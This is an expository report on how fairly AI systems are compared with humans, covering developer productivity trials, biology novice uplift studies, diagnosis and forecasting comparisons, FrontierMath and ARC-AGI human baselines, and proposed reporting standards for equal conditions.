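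A sample of two people is too small to show how much practice matters. Even a clear speed-up among heavy users would be hard to interpret, because people who rely on AI for long enough may become slower without it.

The trial also used light elicitation. Ordinary use of Cursor generated only a few thousand tokens, far fewer than OpenAI's o3 used on an olympiad problem. Becker and colleagues note that running many attempts in parallel and having another model choose among them might have helped, but no one in the trial did this. The 19% figure therefore applies to the tools as developers normally used them in early 2025.

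### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results the following February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
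| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up suggests that the tools improved, and METR thinks AI probably did help developers more by early 2026. But it considers the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

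In METR's (2026) survey, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose this developer has one such task and another that takes 2 hours with or without AI. If both enter the trial, AI cuts the total from 22 hours to 4, a saving of 82%. If the developer submits only the second, AI appears to save nothing. Random assignment can't correct this, because only submitted tasks are randomized.

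Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers who ran AI agents in the background often worked on something else while waiting, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

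METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up, though it adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. An outside reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports the view that the estimates are too low. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers had the most reason to withhold tasks of this kind, but the reanalysis can't show how much AI would have helped on the ones they withheld.

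METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that avoided both kinds of selection, because nobody had to give up AI and nobody could hold a task back. Everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. Each person had eight hours of active work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5, chosen at random. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. However, the pilot measures only the gain from one model over another, not the gain over working without AI.

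Surveys need no control group. In May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work, because finishing tasks faster does not always produce more of what a team needs. But developers in the first trial thought AI had reduced the time they took by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, so survey answers are weak evidence about speed.

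### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that AI could help untrained people misuse biology, and two studies published in February 2026 measured how much it helps novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without human guidance. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

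This trial matched its groups more closely than most. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group, so the AI group got no extra training. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, and only four people in that group reported using AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. The graders did not know who had used AI. The available models did change during the trial, because GPT-5 came out with about two weeks left and the AI group was free to use it.

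The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The range for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out either a large benefit or a large harm from AI on this measure. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a doubling of the odds.

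The researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

Excluding dropouts changed one result. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. These figures include the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Among those who stayed, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Excluding people for something they did after random assignment can make the groups unequal again, for example if struggling people are more likely to quit when they have no AI. That was probably not a large problem here, because 64 people remained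 in each group.

### Novices answering biology questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with tasks that people could do entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours. People with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The others could use the internet but not AI. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

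The study reports this as "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4, which is still clearly a larger gain than in the laboratory. At a control success rate of 5%, the study's 95% range corresponds to success rates about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high with AI, which barely overlaps with the laboratory's range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Assignment to conditions was less rigorous than in the laboratory. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. This controls for differences in ability, but the assignment is not random. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, were randomly assigned to work with or without AI and usually did one long task each.

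The models were largely the same in both studies, so they can't explain the different results. The most likely reason is the kind of task. On a computer, the user can simply copy a model's whole answer, but in a laboratory, even a person with perfect instructions has to carry them out, often using skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. AI can also be wrong about the equipment in the room, which caused volunteers substantial confusion in an earlier study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

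The tools available to the control group also affect the comparison. On the longest computer task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the people with AI scored no better (0.53, against 0.58 without AI). The researchers suspect that much of AI's help would have been in finding that paper. In the laboratory, the control group had eight weeks to search the internet, which may have largely made up for not having AI.

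Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert baseline. This comparison was much less equal, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The experts might have scored higher with the same amount of time as the novices.

### When the model alone beats its users

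On most of the problem sets, the best model working alone also beat the novices using AI. On one set of laboratory questions, the model scored 0.605 and the novices scored 0.422. Part of the difference comes from picking the best model after seeing the scores. The novices did not know which model was best, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers. Where the study gives the average score for models working alone, the novices clearly beat it on every set but one, on which the models averaged 0.411 and the novices 0.413.

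But selection probably doesn't explain all of it. Someone answering a multiple-choice question can match a model by copying its answer. People who score lower than the model must sometimes be asking the question badly, trusting a weaker model or overruling a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This makes copying a good strategy on such tests, though a poor one wherever users can spot the model's mistakes.

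In the best-known early trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal references, and each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

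The doctors given GPT-4 gained about an eighth of the 16-point advantage that GPT-4 alone had over the control group. They received no training in prompting, and 16 of the 25 had never used such tools or used them less than once a month. The researchers, by contrast, had developed their prompt over several rounds. They ran it three times per case and counted all three results, so GPT-4's 92% score was not the result of selecting the best of several attempts.

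Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might have helped the doctors. Those who used language models at least monthly gained an estimated 5 points, while the others gained nothing, but these estimates were far too uncertain to show that experience made the difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested neither the prompting explanation nor the alternative that doctors dismissed correct suggestions. It also cautions that the result does not prove GPT-4 made no difference, since a modest benefit would fit the data.

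The scoring may have favoured GPT-4 too. Doctors earned points by listing findings for and against each possible diagnosis, and a model can write such lists in seconds. A busy doctor may have had the right reasons in mind without typing them all. GPT-4's advantage in diagnosis itself could therefore be smaller than its 16-point lead.

### Ordinary users and determined users

For a hospital planning to give its doctors GPT-4 accounts without training, the 2-point difference between doctors with and without GPT-4 was a better guide than the 92% score. People who knew how to prompt got that score through heavy elicitation, and it overstates what ordinary users gain.

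The opposite error matters more when the question is what a determined person could do. Someone with a strong motive can practise for months, compare models and retry failed requests, or build a scaffold that automates much of this. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and some people hardly used the models at all. Hong and colleagues caution that their result does not estimate the worst case. But they also note that people who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task, so heavier use alone may not be enough.

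Both errors can occur in one trial. Four hours of training is more than most people get before using a chatbot, but much less than a determined user could manage. The size of each error also depends on the product. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial with doctors, the researchers gave a custom version of GPT-4 their own instructions for working through a diagnosis with a doctor. If a company sells a tool like that, ordinary users benefit from careful prompting without learning to do it, and a trial of people writing their own prompts would understate their gain.

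## How often the arms are unequal and how much it changes the result

Audits of many studies are a better guide to how common unequal arms are than famous comparisons between people and AI, because the famous ones attract critics who examine their methods closely. These audits show that researchers often publish too little about their human participants for anyone to judge whether a comparison was equal. A few experiments have also measured how much an inequality changes the result. It can account for anywhere from a small part of the AI's lead to all of it, and it usually changes the conclusion only when the two sides perform similarly.

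### What the audits counted

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of general-purpose AI models. They concluded that researchers' methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Hurried, untrained participants make a model look better than it is, but hand-picked experts can make it look worse, so the finding does not mean that AI's results are generally inflated.

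*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave their screen resolution. Poor documentation doesn't prove that the studies were careless, as Kang and colleagues point out, but it prevents readers from checking whether people and models worked under the same conditions.

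Medical researchers found similar problems before today's chatbots appeared. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) reviewed 82 studies of software that detects disease in medical images. Only 14 tested the software and the professionals on the same cases, taken from outside the data used to develop the software. In those 14, the software detected an average of 87.0% of the patients who had the disease and the professionals detected 86.4%, and the review judged their performance equivalent. However, these averages use only the most accurate result from each study. Researchers who tried several programs had more chances of a high score by luck, which alone could account for the software's 0.6-point lead.

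Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 non-randomised studies of the same kind of software. In 61 of the abstracts, researchers described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 studies as having a high risk of bias, so at least 38 of those 61 studies had a high risk. The median study compared the AI with four experts. If individual doctors' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, the average of four doctors has a typical error of 5 points, which is enough to make a less accurate program look equal to doctors.

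One program diagnosed childhood cataracts with 98% accuracy in an earlier test, but with only 87% accuracy under the stricter conditions of a randomised trial with 350 children, while senior consultants reached 99%.

The bias ratings come from PROBAST, a checklist that covers the patients, the information the software uses, the outcomes and the statistical analysis. It was not designed to detect unequal arms, and none of these areas is specifically about how long the doctors had or how many attempts the software made. A later review of 30 studies, *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, applied the same checklist to language models but left out some questions because they did not fit generative AI.

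No one appears to have published an audit of how often researchers recalibrate, pool, retry or select answers for only one side across forecasting, persuasion, programming, research engineering and diagnosis. These details are usually in a paper's methods section. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, for example, seven models each diagnosed every case four times, and the researchers resubmitted a case up to twice if a model declined to answer. The 30 gastroenterologists received questionnaires of up to ten cases and had two weeks to complete them. The four rounds would favour the AI only if the researchers kept the best one.

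### Recalibrating both sides

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recalibrated both people and AI on the same questions, so their data show what happens when only one side is recalibrated. They wanted to find out whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions about science, facts, long texts and deception, and stated their confidence in each answer. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did the same. The Brier score here compares the stated confidence with whether the answer was correct.

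Xu and colleagues fitted the Platt scaling on 634 questions and tested it on 952 others, so they could not tune it to the test answers. Their scores give four possible comparisons:

| Who gets Platt scaling | People | AI | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.253 | 0.211 | 0.042 |
| Both | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| Only the AI | 0.253 | 0.179 | 0.074 |
| Only the people | 0.223 | 0.211 | 0.012 |

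Scaling improved the people's score by 0.030 and the AI's by 0.032, so applying it to both hardly changed the AI's lead. Applying it only to the AI would have made the lead three-quarters larger, and applying it only to the people would have removed most of it. The AI is ahead in all four cases, but its lead is six times as large when scaling is applied only to the AI as when it is applied only to the people.

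Most of the AI's lead comes from being right more often. It answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the people answered 49.9% correctly. If each side had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, the AI would have scored 0.214 and the people 0.250. This 0.036 difference is about four-fifths of the AI's lead when both sides are recalibrated. Before scaling, the people's stated confidence scored slightly worse than always saying 50%, and the AI's scored barely better than always saying 69%.

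The accuracy figures also depend on pooling. The AI's answer was the most common of 20 attempts, while the human answer was the most common among up to three people. Individual people were right 43.5% of the time, and pooling their answers reduced the AI's lead from 25.4 points to 19.0. The main results do not include the accuracy of a single AI attempt, so readers cannot tell how much the AI gained from its larger pool.

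Pooling may help experts even more. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, physicians answering alone got 73.3% of questions right. Pairs of physicians, with a procedure for settling disagreements, got 91.7%. The AI models as a group got 94.4%, counting a question as correct if at least half of them answered it correctly. The AI's lead is about 21 points over one physician and 3 points over two. However, the pairs answered different questions from the physicians working alone, who answered only 30, so chance may explain part of the difference.

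### Choosing the questions and the viewing time

A comparison can give both arms equal resources and still be uninformative if the questions favour one of them. Xu and colleagues looked for questions on which AI was already known to do much better than laypeople, and the AI led by 19 points. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, did nearly the reverse by choosing tasks on which a model scored below 70%. There, the AI scored 65.3% and groups of three people scored 62.5%.

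Both choices suited research on combining human and AI judgments, but neither gap measures how people compare with AI in general. The studies also used different models and participants, so the choice of questions may not fully explain the difference. The near tie in the second study depends on pooling. If pooling helped people as much as it did in the first study, a single person would have trailed the AI by about nine points instead of three.

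Kang and colleagues tested people on 960 questions from ten visual benchmarks under two conditions. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right. Of 20 AI models, 13 outscored the people limited to 80 milliseconds, and 6 outscored those with unlimited time.

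Even with unlimited viewing time, people could not perform at their best because they could not zoom in. They scored 60.6% on V\*, a benchmark of detailed pictures, while the published human score was 98.95%. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because the published test used the full benchmark and its original answer options. But a model that scored 80% would look superhuman against the first score and fall well below the second.

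### FrontierMath and the eight human teams

Pooling and selection can favour people as well as AI. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI held a contest at MIT to get a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes eight teams of four or five people, a mix of strong undergraduates and subject experts. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, and could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini had one attempt at each problem.

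The average team solved 19% of the problems and o4-mini solved 22%, but 35% of the problems were solved by at least one of the eight teams. o4-mini therefore beat the average team but lost to the eight teams combined. Epoch AI likens the combined figure to pass@8, because eight teams tried each problem and only one had to succeed. The combined figure also relies on oracle selection, since only someone with the answer key could know which team's answer to use.

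Epoch AI considered the average too low, however, because no team had an expert in all four advanced fields. It put the fair human score for the contest at about 20% to 30%, a range that includes the AI's 22%. The AI solved five problems, and the average team solved about 4.4. The 19% average is also a team score, and one mathematician working alone would probably have done worse.

Retries help AI in much the same way. When Epoch AI later ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, the model solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32. This 17-point gain is close to the 16-point gap between the average team and the eight teams combined, though the AI needed four times as many attempts and worked on different problems.

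The contest had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment put o4-mini at about 37%, although it scored only 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjusted human scores may also be much too high.

The contest is of little use for judging current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, which is harder than the three tiers in the contest. The older scores are also not directly comparable with new ones, because Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

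### The human panels behind ARC-AGI

The ARC puzzles belong to a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. Its makers describe each version as fully solvable by people, but the meaning of a 100% human score has changed from version to version.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, and between them they solved every puzzle. Results from two people can show that the puzzles are solvable, but not how well most people do. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, by the benchmark's makers (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 passed the "nominal human baseline" with 88%. That was lower than either person's score, although o3 took a different set of puzzles.

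For the second version, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public, paying each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per puzzle solved. People succeeded in 62% of attempts. The researchers then kept only puzzles that two or more people had at least partly solved within their first two tries, which raised the success rate to 66%. Averaging by puzzle gives 75%, while Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* puts the average human score at 60%.

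The 100% for this version means that each remaining puzzle was solved by at least two people. It pools results across people and covers only the puzzles that were kept, and a puzzle that most people fail can easily qualify. If ten people try a puzzle and each has an independent 25% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed 76% of the time.

The third version replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests with 458 people, who each had one attempt at a game. Each game was beaten by at least two people, so this version again counts as fully solvable. But in the 25 games whose data ARC Prize has published, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

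Scores on this version also depend on how few moves a player needs. ARC Prize first compared the number of moves on each level with that of the second-best human player, then switched to the human median because a single lucky run could set the standard. This switch and a change to the maximum score per level together raised scores by only half a point. The median leaves out people who didn't complete the level, much as METR's task times leave out failed attempts.

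The AI's scaffold made a much larger difference. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The second condition is arguably closer to the human one, because people can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. In the second condition, at its highest reasoning effort setting, the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

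Old gaps on these benchmarks have mostly closed. ARC Prize lists these scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026:

| Version | What the human 100% means | Other human results | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two people together solved every puzzle | 97% and 98% individually | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved every puzzle | 60% to 75% on average | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two people beat every game | 42% of published attempts finished | 100% |

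The last row mixes two measures, since the AI's score depends on the number of moves as well as completion. On the second version, GPT-6.2 is far ahead of the average person but below the panel's 100%, which was not any one person's score.

### Earlier comparisons side by side

The following table covers well-known comparisons from all five fields. It shows how the gap changed when the arms were made closer to equal, either by the researchers or through a calculation from their data. For the two tests of individual forecasting systems, the gaps are differences in Brier score.

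| Comparison | What the AI got | What the people got | Published gap | Gap with closer matching | Did the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, 2024 | Platt scaling | A pooled crowd without scaling | AI ahead by 0.0018 | Neither scaled: crowd ahead by 0.0047. Both scaled: not measured | Yes, without scaling |
| AIA Forecaster, 2025 | Ten runs, a supervisor and Platt scaling | A median of about eight superforecasters | AI ahead by 0.0034 | Both scaled: AI ahead by less. Neither scaled: people ahead by about 0.0015 | The leader depends on the method |
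| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Ten bots, many probably already pooled and recalibrated | Ten professionals without recalibration | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points | Not measured | Unknown |
| Zurich Reddit experiment | The best of 16 drafts | Unpaid users' ordinary comments | AI ahead by 14 percentage points | Not measured | Probably not |
| Coached debaters, 2026 | Long, almost instant replies | Coaching, pay and research time | AI ahead by 4.1 points | Similar length and speed: no difference | Yes |
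| o1-ioi, 2024 olympiad | 10,000 submissions per problem | 50 submissions per problem | AI about 2 points above the gold threshold | 50 submissions: AI about 147 points below | Yes |
| RE-Bench, eight hours, 2024 | The best of several attempts | One attempt | Experts slightly ahead | Single AI runs matched the experts' average 2% to 11% of the time | No, the experts' lead became clearer |
| MAI-DxO, difficult cases, 2026 | A panel played by one model | One generalist without references | AI ahead by 61 points | With references: 47 points. Specialist team: not measured | No, for generalists |

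Several of these cases became well known because people disputed their methods, so the share whose conclusions changed is not an estimate of how often that happens in other comparisons.

### Why small leads are the most fragile

A published lead has two parts:

published lead = lead under equal conditions + advantage from unequal conditions

The order of the two sides reverses only if the advantage is larger than the published lead. FiveThirtyNine's lead reversed because the bot gained more than three times that lead from Platt scaling. In Xu and colleagues' data, the AI gained about five times as much from scaling as FiveThirtyNine did, but it led even without scaling.

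The size of an inequality therefore doesn't determine its importance. In one of Xu and colleagues' sets of deception questions, individual people scored 77.8% and the AI scored 81.7%. Pooling answers from up to three people raised the human score to 83.3%, above the AI's. Across all the questions, pooling raised the human score slightly more but still left people 19 points behind. The reversal also shows how weak a result near parity can be, because this set had 60 questions and the pooled human answers were right on only one more question than the AI's.

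In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the way people viewed the pictures determined whether seven models outscored them, because those models' scores lay between the two human results. It didn't change the outcome for the other 13. The choice of human baseline still matters for some current models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026, above the human averages but below the panel's 100%.

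Claims of parity may be especially vulnerable to chance and unequal conditions. Companies have good reason to announce that a model has caught up with people as soon as it seems to have, when the lead is small and either factor can easily decide who is ahead. When AI is improving quickly, they may therefore announce parity too early. For the AIA Forecaster, the difference between scaling only the AI and scaling neither side was about 0.005. AI forecasts on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year in 2025, so an inequality of that size would make parity appear about four months early.

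When the AI has a large lead, unequal conditions mainly change how big its advantage looks. The diagnostic system stayed far ahead of generalists when they had reference materials, but its lead shrank by 14 correct diagnoses per hundred difficult cases, which would matter to a hospital deciding how much to pay for it.

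## What a fair protocol requires

How closely the conditions for humans and AI must match depends on what the researchers want to know. A test of deployed systems can keep any advantage that a buyer would also get, but a test of skill must give that advantage to both sides or remove it. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test with questions about historical events. If a system can search the internet while answering, its score measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

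*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends removing such advantages by allowing for the differences between human and machine cognition, giving both sides the same trials, and following good practice from psychology experiments. In its demonstration, 134 people and an image classifier had to learn a new class of object from one example. Participants saw five classes with five examples each, then a single example of a new class, and then sorted six more objects. The objects were computer-generated shapes with letters for names, so people could not use what they knew about real things. Participants also saw blurry reminders of each class because people, unlike software, can't store images perfectly.

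| Objects to sort | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, from a class with five examples | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy, from the new class | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard, from a class with five examples | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard, from the new class | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The classifier was ahead only on hard objects from classes with five examples. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have matched objects directly to the blurry reminders, which would have inflated the human scores. But without the reminders, the test would have measured memory as well as learning.

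A fair protocol gives people and models equivalent instructions. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) credits work by Lampinen with showing the importance of carefully matching conditions for people and models. If people get a practice round and the model gets no examples, the model may fail only because it misunderstood the task. The instructions need not be identical, since a person has to know where to click and a model has to know what format to answer in.

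### Describing both sides

A study should report who the human participants were, how the researchers recruited them, and what time, tools, pay and practice they had. For AI, it should report the model version, settings, scaffold, number of runs and any processing of the answers. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* lists the conditions for contestants and the AI solver side by side in one table, a format any study could use.

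*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) contains a more detailed table for a published comparison between two ways of using computing power. It lists the computing used in training and at run time, and the information available to each method. The completed table shows that the study sorted its questions by difficulty using the test's answer key and did not report the computing needed to train one of its models. According to the review, an unreported amount is not evidence that the amount was zero. A table for comparing AI with people could also list the hours that engineers spent on prompts and the hours that participants spent practising.

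Poor descriptions of the model tested can also make AI look worse than it is. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. The typical paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they examined gave the date of testing, and 21.2% of those that tested reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting the model and its settings.

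Researchers now have to say whether the human participants used AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many thresholds for dangerous capabilities refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the experts have AI assistance. A model could pass such a threshold if the experts work alone but miss it if they use last year's model.

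The description should also include how participants were paid. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with and without AI, ran one pilot without rewards for correct answers and another with them. Average accuracy was higher with rewards in 19 of 27 comparisons on mathematics questions. The improvement was small, but even a small improvement can reverse the result when humans and AI perform almost equally well.

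A fair comparison also needs a sound answer key. Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning, and on average they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, worse than guessing between the two options. A model that had learned the official answers could beat people on this task without being better at judging whether remarks are supportive.

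### Fixing the rules and processing both sides alike

Researchers should decide the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and the rule for choosing an answer before they see any results. Otherwise they can try several combinations and publish the one that favours their system. The rule also should not use the correct answers to choose among attempts, which is known as oracle selection.

Researchers should apply any post-processing step to both sides' answers. If they average or recalibrate the AI's forecasts, they should do the same to the human forecasts, using the same method. They should fit a separate recalibration constant for each side, because people and models may be underconfident to different degrees. They should fit both constants on questions that don't count towards the final score.

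*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the most detailed official advice on keeping tuning and test data separate. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes and the European Union. It calls tuning on the final test questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Fitting a single recalibration constant takes far fewer questions than refining a complicated prompt, so a study that only recalibrates can keep most of its questions for the final test.

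A fair protocol compares individuals with individuals and groups with groups. In FutureEval, for example, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals and, separately, those of ten bots, using the same rule for both. The groups should be about the same size, and each member's score should appear next to the group's.

### Reporting more than the best result

The result of one unprocessed attempt belongs beside the headline figure. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, contains a sample table for an imaginary model that shows why:

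| Scaffold | Time and tokens | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Mean of five | 47.3% |
| Improved | Standard | Mean of five | 52.6% |
| Improved | Extended | Best of five | 63.7% |

The better scaffold adds 5.3 points. The score rises another 11.1 points in the last row, but that row changes both the budget and the selection method, so a reader can't tell which change mattered more. A fourth row, with the extended budget and the mean of five attempts, would separate the two effects.

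Where time or money affects performance, a study should also report results at several budgets, as the RE-Bench study did.

The margin of error has to reflect the choice of people and the variation between runs, as well as the choice of questions. If every person and every run covers every question, a simple approximation is

variance of the gap = A²/P + B²/R + C²/Q

where P, R and Q are the numbers of people, runs and questions. A is the standard deviation of individual people's scores, B is that of the model's scores from run to run, and C is that of the gap from question to question. Suppose that A is 10 points, B is 2 and C is 40. With ten people, ten runs and 100 questions, the gap between the averages has a typical error of 5.1 points. Using 1,000 questions lowers this to 3.5, but no number of questions can bring it below 3.2, because the study still has only ten people.

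*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents a method for separating such sources of variation. It warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may confuse different kinds of performance or misstate the uncertainty. NIST tested its statistical models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Researchers could use the same framework to treat people as a further source of variation.

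Claims that a system has beaten the best human need particular caution, because the top score tends to rise with the number of people tested, just as it does with the number of models. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of people a system outperforms, and note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify.

Human baselines also go out of date. STREAM describes human performance as a more static point of comparison than the latest models, which is true only while people keep the same tools. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* covers problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, and warns that the fastest times on the newest problems are the most likely to involve AI help. A new baseline should therefore state whether people could use AI, and ideally test them both with and without it. It should also repeat some old questions, so that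 researchers can tell whether people have improved or the new questions are easier.

### What current standards cover

The best-known guidance on the human side comes from Wei and colleagues' *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They used measurement research to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines, and turned these recommendations into the checklist for their audit. According to the paper's lay summary, they looked at how psychology, economics and political science measure differences between groups of people, and found that many AI studies test too few people or, in effect, give people and AI different tasks.

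STREAM takes much of its section on human baselines from this work. It cites Wei and colleagues for the advice to calculate in advance how many people a study needs, avoid bias in recruitment, and give participants enough time, suitable tools and good incentives. It also credits them with the advice to report comparable statistics with margins of error for both sides, and with the warning that a shortened or modified human test may no longer be comparable with the AI's. This advice covers how to describe the human side, much of how to match conditions, and part of how to treat uncertainty. None of the advice the section credits to them deals with recalibrating human answers, pooling them or choosing the best of several attempts.

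STREAM and the international network's guidance cover different parts of a fair protocol:

| Requirement | STREAM | International network |
|---|---|---|
| Describe both sides | People and models | Models only |
| Fix the rules in advance | State whether the conditions that would disprove the conclusions were registered | Advance registration is best practice |
| Process both sides alike | Disclose important differences between the tests | No rule for human answers |
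| Tune on separate data | No separate item | Yes, for models |
| Show typical as well as best results | Usually the mean, the maximum or both, with a reason | Choose and report a suitable way of combining attempts |
| Show several budgets | Report other test conditions or explain their absence | Report the reasoning effort used |
| Measure uncertainty | People and models | Repeated runs, and statistically robust human baselines |
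| Renew human baselines | No item | No rule |

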